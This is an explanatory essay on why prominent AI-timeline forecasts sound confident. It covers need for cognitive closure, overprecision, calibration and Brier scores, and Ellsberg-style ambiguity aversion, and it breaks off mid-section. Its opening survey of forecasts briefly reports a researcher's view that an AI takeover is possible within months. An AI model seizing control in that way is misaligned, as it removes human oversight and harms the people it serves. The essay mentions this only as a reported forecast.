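# Need for closure and the public appetite for confident AI predictions

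## What makes a forecast confident, calibrated or overconfident

Need for closure is the desire for any definite answer to a question rather than continued uncertainty. Psychologists study it as a general feature of human judgment. It is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because many people want to know what AI will do and when, but the evidence supports only a wide range of answers. An "AI timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world.

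Many of the best-known timelines sound sure. Elon Musk expects AI to surpass humans in every field by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT (Jin, 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*). *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026), a News International article about the views of Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that AI more capable than any human "is set to arrive" and should change humanity's future in 2027. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, places humanity "on the eve of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand. But in the same interview, he said it was "hard to have a strong intuition" about what such systems could do and how quickly (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

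Informed people give different dates in their AI forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions to one report on the speed of AI research. The safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and a separate section covered the sceptics. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that AI is as likely as not to become transformative by 2038, but that it could happen within nine months. Some of the spread comes from people using the same name for different events. Ord thinks most of it comes from ignorance, and Forethought's *Broad Timelines* starts from the premise that "there just isn't enough evidence to pin it down".

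If nobody can date advanced AI closely, why do so many prominent predictions sound sure, and do audiences cause it?

Speaker confidence is how sure of themselves a speaker sounds, whatever the content of the forecast. It differs from stated uncertainty, which is the uncertainty in the forecast itself, given as a probability, a range or a qualifying word. Altman's remark about the eve of the singularity sounds very confident but gives no date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) has a firm-sounding subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Qualifying words can tell readers very little about how likely an event is. In the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), superintelligent AI "may" arrive "as soon as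 next year", which a reader could take to mean a 5% chance or a 60% one.

### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

Whether a forecaster is too sure depends on what happens afterwards. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a method as calibrated if events with a declared probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. Things a forecaster puts at 70% should therefore happen about 70% of the time. A single outcome hardly tests this, because a 70% event that fails to happen is compatible with perfect calibration. Human-level AI can arrive only once, so anyone who wants to check how well calibrated an AI-timeline forecaster is has to use many smaller predictions.

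A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing little. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, ran a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a number μ from a bell curve centred on zero, then drew the outcome from a second bell curve centred on μ. Both curves had variance 1. One forecaster knew μ and used the second curve as the forecast. Another ignored μ and always forecast the long-run pattern, a bell curve centred on zero with variance 2. Both passed the standard calibration check, but a range meant to hold the outcome 80% of the time is about 2.6 units wide for the first forecaster and 3.6 for the second.

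Forecasts differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated they are, or how far they depart from an uninformative baseline. For a yes-or-no question, that baseline is the usual frequency of such events, and for a date it is a very wide range. Gneiting and colleagues' rule is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, so confidence is not a fault in itself. Audiences can see how sharp a forecast is as soon as it is published, because sharpness depends only on the forecast. Calibration also depends on outcomes, so audiences can't check it for years when a forecast is about 2035.

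The Brier score combines the two in one number. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it for rain forecasts. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *xᵢ*)²

where *n* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability stated in forecast *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better; zero is perfect. The original formula in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, counts the rain column and the no-rain column separately and so comes out exactly twice as large. Brier's worked example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. On the modern scale the forecaster scored about 0.10. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and saying 0% every time, which sounds much more decisive, 0.30.

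A little algebra shows why exaggeration does not pay in the long run. If events of some kind really happen with frequency *q* and a forecaster always states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't control the last term, and the squared gap is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 50% has 0.25, and a forecast of 95% has about 0.27, the worst of the three. Brier wrote that a forecaster who uses only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

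That holds only over many forecasts, and only if somebody keeps score. When the event happens, as it does seven times in ten in this example, the forecaster who said 95% gets a better score (0.0025) than the honest one (0.09).

### Three kinds of overconfidence, and a different fault

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three things, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated:

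- **Overestimation** is thinking one has done better than one has. A student believes that five answers on a quiz were right when only three were.
- **Overplacement** is wrongly thinking one has done better than other people. A student expects the top score in the class when half the class did better.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure of what one knows, so that stated ranges are too narrow or probabilities too extreme. Asked for a range that is 90% certain to contain the length of the Nile, people tend to give one that is too tight.

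Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but rate themselves below others. In one experiment Moore and Healy cite, participants gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student at a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. On easy tasks, people underestimate their scores and rate themselves above others. Overprecision is more consistent. Across the studies Moore and Healy review, 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time, and asking the question differently changes the size of the effect but doesn't turn it into underprecision. So a forecaster can rate themselves below rival forecasters and still give far too narrow a range of dates. The wider literature also calls for caution, because by Moore and Healy's count about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined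 overestimation and only 31% examined overprecision, the kind that matters most for AI timelines.

Overprecision, which means giving ranges that are too narrow, is easy to confuse with directional error, which means missing mostly on one side. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% ranges for the dates of ten AI milestones. If only four dates fall inside their ranges, with three milestones early and three late, the forecaster is overprecise. If nine of the ten milestones arrive before the forecaster's median dates, the error is directional. The forecaster consistently expects progress too late, and wider ranges would include more of the actual dates without correcting that.

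Counting hits doesn't distinguish a range that is too narrow from one in the wrong place, because both can miss. In Brier's table of 85 real rain forecasts, a good part of the error came from overestimating the chance of rain. It rained less often than the forecasters expected in every band above the lowest. When they put the chance at 80% or more, it rained half the time, and when they put it at 20–39%, it rained only 10% of the time. The first result alone could be explained by overconfidence, but forecasters whose probabilities were merely too extreme would have seen *more* rain than they expected at the low end. The scored record of public AI predictions needs the same check for bias in one direction.

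Less than three months before Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 update, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a probability of under 4% that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more that month. They then estimated, from a report by the evaluation group METR, that it was. An event with a 4% chance can happen even if the model is sound, but the forecasters took this one as a sign that their model was wrong, which seems right. However, a single case of faster progress than expected can't show whether the model's range of outcomes was too narrow or its forecasts were too slow overall.

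### What one date leaves out

An invented forecaster will be useful from here on. Asked when advanced AI will arrive, she gives a 10% chance that it comes by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 90% by the end of 2055. (What counts as "advanced AI" she has defined in advance, which real forecasters often fail to do.)

Her median is 2033, meaning she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. Her 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2055, so she gives a 10% chance that it happens earlier and a 10% chance that it happens later or never.

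Her mode, the single most likely date, falls before her median. She puts 40% on the five years from 2029 to 2033, about 8 percentage points a year, and another 40% on the following twenty-two years, less than 2 points a year. If her mode is 2030, with a 10% chance, she still thinks there is a 90% chance that the event won't happen that year. Timelines often have this lopsided shape. In an exchange with a reader, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, explained that uncertainty is spread over more years in the late tail, partly because growth in computing power and human labour slows the further ahead one projects. The gap between mode and median can cause confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had to add a note to *AI 2027* explaining that the year in the title was their mode.

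Suppose a journalist reports only "2033". *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "consuming point estimates and discarding the error bars" among the errors people make with forecasts. Readers of the report can't tell this forecaster from one whose interval was 2031 to 2035. They don't see the long late tail or the 10% chance of arrival by 2028, which may be the most important number she gave for somebody deciding whether to prepare now. If 2033 passes without advanced AI, her original numbers already imply a new median in the early 2040s. She will seem to be moving the date to readers who knew only "2033", even though she hasn't changed her mind.

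The single date also distorts the scoring. We can treat her forecast as answers to three questions, whether advanced AI will have arrived by 2028, by 2033 and by 2055. We can then compare it with the version a reader might take away, that advanced AI will certainly arrive after 2028 and by 2033.

| When advanced AI arrives | Brier score of her forecast (10%, 50%, 90%) | Brier score of the certain version (0%, 100%, 100%) |
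|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 2029–2033 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 2034–2055 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| After 2055, or never | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Average, weighted by her own probabilities | 0.14 | 0.23 |

If her probabilities are sound, the certain version is clearly the worse forecast, but it has a 40% chance of a perfect score, which hers cannot get.

### The argument to be tested

A common explanation for sure-sounding AI predictions puts much of the responsibility on the people listening. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

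1. Many listeners want a definite answer about what AI will do and when.
2. They read a forecaster's confidence as a sign of knowledge.
3. Being wrong costs confident forecasters little.
4. The media and policymakers select such forecasters over more cautious ones.
5. So prominent AI predictions are more confident than the evidence warrants.

AI forecasts could be overconfident even if public demand for confidence isn't the cause. In the experiments that Moore and Healy review, people gave ranges that were much too narrow even when they were answering trivia questions and had no public to please. AI forecasters may have the same habit. Audiences contribute to overconfidence only if their demand leads forecasters to state more confidence than they privately have, or makes the more confident forecasters more prominent.

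Judging a forecaster's confidence also requires a standard for what the evidence supported at the time, which can't be determined from the outcome alone. If AI surpasses humans in every field by the end of 2028, Musk's date will have been right, but it will still be an open question whether anyone in September 2026 had grounds for saying "at the latest".

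## The need for cognitive closure

The claim that many listeners want a definite answer about AI draws on a theory the psychologist Arie Kruglanski developed in the 1980s. He distinguished the need for *nonspecific* closure, which is a desire for any definite answer, from the need for *specific* closure, which is a desire for a particular answer.

A translator who hopes to hear that AI is decades away from doing her job has a need for specific closure. Someone with a strong need for nonspecific closure could be equally content with a prediction of 2028 or 2060, as long as it sounded settled. *Motivated thinking*, a handbook chapter on how wishes affect reasoning, similarly distinguishes wanting to reach a desired conclusion from wanting, for example, a clear and concise decision.

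The difference matters when explaining why a forecaster is popular. If investors in AI companies like early dates, they will like a forecaster who predicts one, whether or not the forecaster sounds sure. Only a need for nonspecific closure would make a definite forecast attractive regardless of its date. Audiences presumably have both motives, so a fair test has to vary how sure the forecaster sounds while keeping the date the same.

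In *Motivated closing of the mind*, Kruglanski and Webster (1996) treat the need for closure as both a stable trait that varies between people and a state that a situation can bring on in anyone. Some people instead want to avoid closure, and they put off judgment and keep thinking of alternatives.

### Seizing and freezing

Kruglanski and Webster trace the effects of the need for closure to two tendencies. Urgency is the inclination to reach closure as soon as possible, which makes people seize on the first usable answer. Permanence is the inclination to keep closure for as long as possible, which makes people freeze on the answer they have. Both spare people the discomfort of not knowing. Seizing gives way to freezing when a belief turns "from a hesitant conjecture to a subjectively firm fact".

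Suppose a listener with a strong need for closure hears the invented forecaster give her 10%, 50% and 90% dates for advanced AI. The theory predicts that he will settle on her median, 2033, because it is the easiest to remember, and won't consider the other dates further. If she later moves her median to 2038, he will tend to keep the old date and look for reasons to discount the new one.

*When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition* (Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny, 2016) reviews several experiments that support both halves of the theory. In one, Mayseless and Kruglanski flashed digits on a screen and let participants look again as often as they liked before naming them. Participants they had motivated to avoid closure looked more often than those they had motivated to reach it. In another of their experiments, people with a high need for closure came up with fewer hypotheses and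 settled on one sooner.

People with a high need for closure are often more confident in their judgments, even though they have considered less information. One plausible reason is that someone who has thought of only one answer has nothing to compare it with. If so, the need for closure could lead forecasters to be overprecise, as well as leading audiences to prefer overprecise forecasts.

Closure ends thinking about a question, so anything that makes thinking unpleasant should make closure more attractive. *The need for closure concept disclosed* (Roets, 2007) lists deadlines, background noise, tiredness and dull tasks among the conditions that raise the need for closure. The need falls when people enjoy the thinking or have the consequences of a hasty mistake clearly in mind. A student choosing a degree, for example, has good reason to worry about getting the date of superintelligence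 wrong, while a tired commuter reading about it on a phone has almost nothing to lose by settling on a bad forecast.

The need for closure doesn't always make people think less. In an experiment by Jaśko and colleagues, described by Strojny and colleagues, participants saw a board of 25 covered squares, each hiding one of two colours, and had to say which colour was more common. When they had no other information and uncovering squares was free, participants with a high need for closure uncovered more squares. When each square cost something, the difference disappeared. Consumers with a high need for closure also searched for more information when choosing between two unfamiliar brands.

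Strojny and colleagues suggest that urgency and permanence can conflict. If a person suspects that a quick answer is wrong, it will not last, so they work harder to find one that will. Kruglanski wrote that "no one would consciously adopt a closure that she or he adjudged invalid". Need for closure may therefore not always draw people to confident AI predictions. Someone who badly wants to know when advanced AI will arrive, but realises that nobody knows, may reject the confident forecaster and go on reading. Their need for closure would then lead them to seek out more predictions without making them prefer the surer ones.

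### Listeners with and without an opinion

In experiments published in 1993 and 1994, Kruglanski, Webster and their collaborators examined how the need for closure affects a person's response to persuasion. In the design Strojny and colleagues describe, participants read about a court case and then discussed the verdict with a partner, who was really the experimenter's assistant and always took the opposite side. Some participants had also received a legal opinion setting out both parties' arguments, which gave them more to base a verdict on than the others had.

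The effect of the need for closure depended on whether participants had read the legal opinion. Among those who had, people with a high need for closure were more confident in their verdict, and harder to persuade, than people with a high need to avoid closure. Among those who hadn't, people with a high need for closure were less confident and easier to persuade. Strojny and colleagues propose that people without a firm answer can get one from whoever is persuading them, even if that means dropping a first guess.

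The legal opinion gave both sides of the case, yet it made the participants who most wanted an answer more sure of theirs. Reading a balanced account of the AI debate might have the same effect.

Strojny and colleagues also review a study of immigrants by Kosic and colleagues, which found something similar outside the laboratory. A high need for closure strengthened immigrants' attachment to whichever way of life they encountered first after arriving. Immigrants with this need assimilated less if they first lived among people of their own ethnic group, and more if their surroundings made them deal with people from the host country.

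Two predictions about AI follow:

- People with a high need for closure who have no view about AI will seize on a definite forecast, probably the first they come across.
- People with a high need for closure who already have a view will resist a contrary forecast, however sure the forecaster sounds.

Together, they imply that a confident forecaster has the most to gain from people who are new to the subject. Someone who decided years ago that AI is mostly hype already has closure. Musk's "by 2028 at the latest" doesn't add to it, and may annoy that person more than a hedged forecast would.

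The courtroom experiment only partly supports the prediction about newcomers. The experimenters varied how much participants knew, but not how sure the assistant sounded. They showed that people who need closure and lack a basis for an opinion are open to persuasion, but not whether a confident persuader sways them more than a cautious one.

Marchlewska and colleagues studied belief in conspiracy theories in two experiments with 700 Polish adults in total, one of which used a story about the European Union's plans for helping refugees in Poland. PsyPost (2017) quotes their conclusion that people with a high need for closure adopt a conspiratorial explanation when it is prominent and the event lacks a clear official one. There is no official answer to when advanced AI will arrive either. But the Polish participants adopted an explanation that happened to be in front of them, and people with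 the same need might accept a dull AI forecast if it were the prominent one.

Psychologists have found a related effect with news messages whose story contradicts the headline. A pause between the headline and the story gives the headline more weight in people's judgments, mainly among people with a high need for closure, who seem to settle on an answer before the story starts. This would make the wording of headlines especially important in AI coverage, since qualifications tend to come later.

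### The scale and the dispute about it

To find out who has a high need for closure, researchers mostly use a questionnaire from Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*. It has 42 items, which people rate according to how far they agree, and covers five facets:

| Facet | Example of an item |
|---|---|
| Preference for order | Liking to keep every belonging where it belongs |
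| Preference for predictability | Disliking to enter a situation without knowing what to expect |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | "I don't like situations that are uncertain" |
| Closed-mindedness | Not usually consulting many opinions before forming one's own |
| Decisiveness | Usually seeing "the one best solution very quickly" |

Webster and Kruglanski intended the total score to measure a single thing. In 1997 Neuberg, Judice and West objected that it doesn't, because the items were not consistent enough with each other and some facets did not correlate with the others. They proposed two separate factors, one for decisiveness and one for preference for structure, which combined the other four facets.

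The objection matters in practice because someone who hates uncertainty but agonises over every decision could get the same total score as someone who is relaxed about uncertainty and decides in seconds. Of the two, only the first badly wants somebody to tell them when advanced AI will arrive.

Neuberg and colleagues also suggested that decisiveness might capture seizing, and the preference for structure freezing. Kruglanski and his co-authors replied by calling the critique "psychometric nay-saying" and dismissing the suggested link to seizing and freezing as pure speculation. But the evidence on the scale's structure has largely supported Neuberg. Roets reviews samples from the United States, Europe and South Korea in which researchers could defend either one factor or two. Decisiveness nevertheless kept separating from the other facets and correlated negatively with them.

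Roets and his supervisor, Alain Van Hiel, thought the wording was the problem. Seeing the best solution very quickly is an ability rather than a need, and people who are bad at deciding may feel the need for a quick solution most. Roets and Van Hiel therefore wrote new decisiveness items about the wish to decide, such as "I'm dying to reach a solution very quickly". They later cut the questionnaire to 15 items, and researchers now use this short version to measure the need for closure as a single trait.

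The new wording fixes the measurement of the need, but researchers can't tell from a score whether a person is more prone to seizing or to freezing. Roets, Van Hiel and Cornelis tested in 2006 whether the two factors of the original scale matched those processes, and Strojny and colleagues report that the factors did not. A questionnaire alone therefore can't show whether a listener will welcome or resist a confident AI prediction. Researchers also have to ask whether the listener already has an opinion.

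### Similar traits

The need for closure overlaps with intolerance of uncertainty but is distinct from it. Clinical psychologists developed the idea of intolerance of uncertainty mainly to explain chronic worry. People who have it find uncertain situations threatening and hard to bear, even when there is only a small chance that something bad will happen. Someone with a high need for closure wants the question answered, whereas someone intolerant of uncertainty may want the threat removed, and can also get relief by avoiding the subject. A firm prediction that AI will take over their job in 2027 gives the first person an answer but might give the second more to worry about.

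Need for cognition is the enjoyment of effortful thinking. People low in it avoid mental work, which often looks like seizing. But a low need for cognition is different from a high need for closure. In the experiment with covered squares, people with a high need for closure did extra work when it could lead to a better answer. A low need for cognition also doesn't reliably go with a taste for bold advice. In one set of experiments on advisors, people who enjoy thinking were, if anything, more drawn to the extreme advisor.

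Dogmatism is the rigid defence of an existing system of beliefs, often with deference to an authority. It resembles freezing, but a dogmatic person defends particular beliefs. Dogmatism therefore wouldn't explain why participants in the courtroom experiment gave way when they had no legal opinion. A noisy room or a deadline can also temporarily raise anyone's need for closure without making them dogmatic.

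### Tests with confident speakers and hedged science

Researchers have tested more directly whether people with a high need for closure follow confident speakers. Wesson (2005), in *The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty*, ran nine experiments in which speakers answered with different degrees of verbal confidence. The effect of confidence on people's choices depended on the kind of task and on their need for closure. *A Strong Argumentative Orientation Makes the Cognitive Closure Easier* (Coppola, Girandola and Camus, 2020) reports that in a related paper by Wesson and Pulford, which used a knowledge task, people high in need for closure relied more on the speaker's confidence when choosing an answer.

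This is the result premise 1 requires, with two reservations. First, both works date from 2005, before Roets and Van Hiel published their new decisiveness items, so the measure of need for closure available then still had the old problem. Second, somebody in the room might know the answer to a general-knowledge question, but a listener has good reason to doubt that anybody knows when advanced AI will arrive.

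A larger test with a different task found no such difference. Researchers gave 1,018 participants a restaurant recommendation from a reviewer who sounded either certain or uncertain. Certainty made the recommendation slightly more persuasive, by a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, but the effect was not detectably stronger among people with a high need for closure. An effect that small leaves little room for differences between people, and a sample of this size could easily miss a modest difference. If the result holds up, confident speakers may persuade people for reasons that have little to do with a wish for closure. For example, people could take confidence as a sign of knowledge whether or not uncertainty bothers them.

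Other traits may matter more than the need for closure. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that less reflective thinkers take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective ones tend to take it as a sign of incompetence.

Coppola and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving French undergraduates a fact sheet about an invented outbreak of a sexually transmitted infection. One version said that 250 infections had been registered in the country. The other said "already 250", and added phrases such as "no less than" and "up to" elsewhere. These additions suggest that the disease is serious without adding evidence. Students with a high need for closure rated the second version as better and more convincing, and thought about it less, while those with a low need for closure preferred the first.

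The phrases didn't make the facts more certain. "Up to 6,000" new cases a year is strictly a vaguer claim than "6,000". So the experiment suggests that people who want closure like to know what conclusion to draw, which is different from liking a narrow range. A phrase such as "superintelligence is arriving" could satisfy them without giving a date.

The most direct evidence on hedged science comes from a survey of 2,008 American adults. Researchers asked them how much they wanted scientists to explain caveats, to share preliminary results, to streamline their findings into definite conclusions, and to report only established science. They also gave them the 15-item need for closure scale. The correlations, on which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, were:

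| What people wanted from scientists | Average agreement (1–5) | Correlation with need for closure |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats and limitations explained | 4.01 | 0.09 |
| Preliminary results shared | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Definite, streamlined conclusions | 3.36 | 0.31 |
| Established science only | 3.27 | 0.38 |

People with a high need for closure did want more definite science, but the relation is modest. A correlation of 0.38 means that need for closure accounts for about 14% of the variation in people's wish to hear only established findings. Those with a high need for closure also wanted slightly more caveats than other people did. Part of this may come from a habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes, because agreement raised the score on every item. Even so, the averages don't fit well with the idea that the public can't bear uncertainty, since respondents agreed more with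 having the caveats explained than with having them removed, at least when asked in general terms.

Predictions about advanced AI are far from established science, so a listener who wants only settled findings might reject all of them, including the confident ones.

Premise 1 is that *many* listeners want a definite answer about what AI will do and when. Psychologists have tested the general part of this claim, and the evidence supports it fairly well. People differ in their need for closure, circumstances raise and lower it, and it affects how they take in information. Informed people have this need too. On a need for closure scale that ran up to 6, scientists averaged 3.87 and laypeople 4.01.

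These studies do not show how many people want a definite answer about AI. The scale ranks people against each other and has no score above which a person counts as wanting closure. In the American survey, the average was 3.14 out of 5, where 3 meant that the statements described the respondent "moderately well". None of the studies included questions about AI or about when any event would happen. Any link between a general need for closure and demand for confident AI timelines is therefore an inference, which is reasonable for newcomers to the subject but weak for people who have already made up their minds.

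An inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers would measure participants' need for closure and ask what they already believed about AI. They would then tell half the participants that advanced AI will arrive in 2033, and give the other half the invented forecaster's 10%, 50% and 90% dates. If the theory is right, the single date should do best among people with a high need for closure and no prior view, and should lose that advantage among those who were already sure of a different date.

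## Ambiguity aversion

Ambiguity aversion means preferring a bet with known probabilities to a comparable bet with unknown ones. Economists call uncertainty "risk" when the probabilities are known, as with a fair coin, and "ambiguity" when they are unknown or disputed. Some people are bothered by not knowing the odds, so they can prefer a forecast of "50%" to one of "30 to 70%" even if they don't need a final answer.

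AI timelines are ambiguous. The economist Daniel Ellsberg, who made ambiguity a subject of research, expected to find it where information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and where people's expectations differ widely. He gave the results of research and development as an example.

### The urn with 90 balls

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) asks readers to imagine a ball drawn at random from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Readers first choose between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. They then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

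People often bet on red in the first choice and on "black or yellow" in the second. Both bets seem sensible because the number of winning balls is known, 30 for red and 60 for black or yellow, while the number for each alternative depends on the unknown mix.

But no single set of probabilities fits both picks. If people want the best chance of winning, choosing red over black means that

P(red) > P(black)

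and choosing black or yellow over red or yellow means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

P(yellow) is on both sides, so it cancels, which leaves P(black) > P(red). To justify both picks, a person would have to believe that the urn holds both fewer than 30 black balls and more than 30. Risk aversion can't explain this, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

The statistician Leonard Savage argued that a rational person's choices always fit some set of probabilities. Ellsberg tried such problems informally on colleagues, and several, including Savage, kept to their choices after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict with Savage's axioms.

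### Judging a bet by its worst case

The maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out formally in 1989, makes sense of the two picks. A person who follows it considers every set of probabilities that seems plausible, works out the bet's expected value under each, and values the bet at the lowest result:

value of a bet = min over *p* in *C* of E*ₚ*[payoff]

where *C* is the collection of plausible probabilities and E*ₚ* is the expected value under one of them. The person then chooses the bet with the highest such value. In the urn, the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60.

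| Bet on | Expected value if 30 balls are black | Lowest expected value (maxmin) | Ellsberg's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $33.33 | $0 | $8.33 |
| Red or yellow | $66.67 | $33.33 | $41.67 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Maxmin ranks red above black, and black or yellow above red or yellow, as people do. It avoids the contradiction by using different probabilities for different bets. The worst case for a bet on black is that there are no black balls, and the worst case for a bet on red or yellow is that there are no yellow ones.

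Ellsberg thought that considering only the worst case would discard a person's evidence. He proposed mixing the worst case with the person's best guess. The last column of the table gives the best guess a weight of one quarter, as in his worked example. This weight rises as evidence accumulates, so ambiguity matters less. He also noticed that the rule favours familiar actions over untried ones, which may partly explain why governments delay acting on disputed forecasts.

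Suppose a ticket pays $100 if advanced AI arrives by the end of 2033, and the plausible probabilities range from 30% to 70%. Under maxmin, the ticket is worth $30. A ticket that pays $100 if advanced AI doesn't arrive by then is also worth $30, even though anyone holding both tickets is certain to get $100. A defender of Savage would object that the best guess already accounts for the bad possibilities, so maxmin counts them twice. Ellsberg imagined a cautious person replying that they would bet on their best guess for pennies, but that when the stakes are important they also want to know how much they could reasonably expect to lose.

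The reply makes sense for someone choosing what to do, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to state a probability. The Brier score is calculated from a single number, so a forecaster who considers 30% to 70% plausible, with no reason to lean either way, should enter 50%.

### When people accept unclear odds

People often bet on unclear odds in subjects they know. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, had 55 students answer general-knowledge questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. The students could then bet on their answer or on a lottery whose chance of winning matched the likelihood they had stated. Someone who was 75% sure, for example, could instead draw from a bag in which 75 of the 100 chips were winners.

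When students were at least 75% sure of their answers, paid students bet on them rather than the lottery 55% of the time, and unpaid students did so 69% of the time. When they were no more than 50% sure, these figures fell to 29% and 22%. A general dislike of ambiguity would have made the lottery the more popular choice at every level of confidence, because a feeling of being 75% sure is much vaguer than a count of chips.

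In another of the experiments, 23 students who knew a lot about either politics or football, but not both, ranked a bet on each subject and a lottery, all of which they judged equally likely to win. They ranked the bet on their strong subject first 56% of the time, the lottery 21% and the bet on their weak subject 23%. This preference reduced their chances of winning, since bets on the strong subject won only 60% of the time, compared with 69% for the lottery. The students were overconfident about both subjects, but more so about the one they knew well.

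Heath and Tversky explain this in terms of credit and blame. Football experts can take credit for a correct prediction and call the result an upset if they are wrong. People who know nothing about football get no credit for a lucky guess and look foolish after a wrong one.

Their findings may apply more to AI forecasters than to audiences. Even without encouragement from the public, a researcher who feels competent may gladly stake a reputation on a vague judgment about 2028 and be too sure of it.

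Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, proposed that people mind ambiguity mainly when they compare it with something clearer, or compare themselves with someone better informed. Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, describe one of Fox and Tversky's tests, in which 141 Stanford students said how much they would pay for a ticket that could win $100. Each ticket was for one of two bags of 100 chips, one with 50 red and 50 black and the other with an unknown mix. Students who priced a ticket for each bag offered an average of $24.34 for the known mix and $14.85 for the unknown one. Students who saw only one bag offered about the same for either, averaging $17.94 for the known mix and $18.42 for the unknown one.

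If that is right, readers should hardly mind a wide range in an AI forecast they see by itself. They would mind it more in an article that also quoted someone who gave an exact figure.

However, Arlo-Costa and Helzner got a different result from 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student first priced a $55 ticket for only one bag. Offers were still much higher for the known mix, averaging $15.33 against $5.42 in one pair of groups and $13.65 against $6.40 in another. The researchers assigned whole class sections to the groups, so differences between classes might explain some of the gap, though probably not all of it in both pairs. Fox and Tversky had already suggested that people who see only the unknown bag may think of a 50–50 bag unprompted, which is plausible but makes their hypothesis hard to refute.

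People may also dislike uncertainty more when the answer seems knowable. In one of Heath and Tversky's questions, 67% of 184 people preferred guessing whether a random share would rise tomorrow to guessing whether it had risen yesterday. The two guesses were equally uncertain to them, but other people already knew yesterday's result. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose that people dislike betting when they feel relatively ignorant only to the extent that they see the answer as knowable. If so, listeners who suspect that AI companies secretly know when advanced AI will arrive should be more bothered by a wide range of possible dates than listeners who think nobody knows.

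### Long shots and losses

Ellsberg's bets all offer gains with fairly good odds. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, also tested small chances and losses, with 501 participants in all. Each participant picked a colour and then chose between two bags of chips. One bag had a known share of winning (or losing) chips. The other had an unknown mix of colours, and the participant won (or lost) if a chip of their colour was drawn. The known bag's chance of winning (or losing) was 50% when there were two possible colours and 10% when there were ten.

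Most participants were close to neutral toward ambiguity. In the four conditions with only gains or only losses, 63% to 78% switched between the bags at about the point where the odds were equal. These participants still had to pick a bag in the direct choice, so the table also gives the figures without them.

| What was at stake | Chose the unknown mix, all participants | Chose the unknown mix, without neutral participants |
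|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% |

The people who weren't neutral avoided ambiguity when they had a moderate chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss, and sought it in the other two conditions. Each condition had only 17 to 26 of these people, but the pattern matches earlier studies.

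Some of the ambiguity seeking in those earlier studies may come from people misjudging the odds. Heath and Tversky report unpublished work by Parayre and Kahneman in which 74% of participants preferred a 0–15% chance of winning $100 to a 7.5% chance, and 12% preferred the exact figure. But when other participants compared a 0–10% chance with a 5% chance, 47% judged the range more likely and 28% the exact figure. Kocher and colleagues' design is less open to this explanation because participants had no reason to think their own colour was more common than the others.

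A range doesn't always put people off. "Between 0 and 10%" may make advanced AI by 2028 sound more likely than "5%" does. A translator who will probably lose her job to AI might prefer a vague forecast because it leaves more room for hope.

### Experts who disagree

Consider three answers to the question of whether advanced AI will arrive by the end of 2033:

- One expert says that the chance is 50%.
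- One expert says that it is somewhere from 30% to 70%.
- Two equally credible experts say 30% and 70%.

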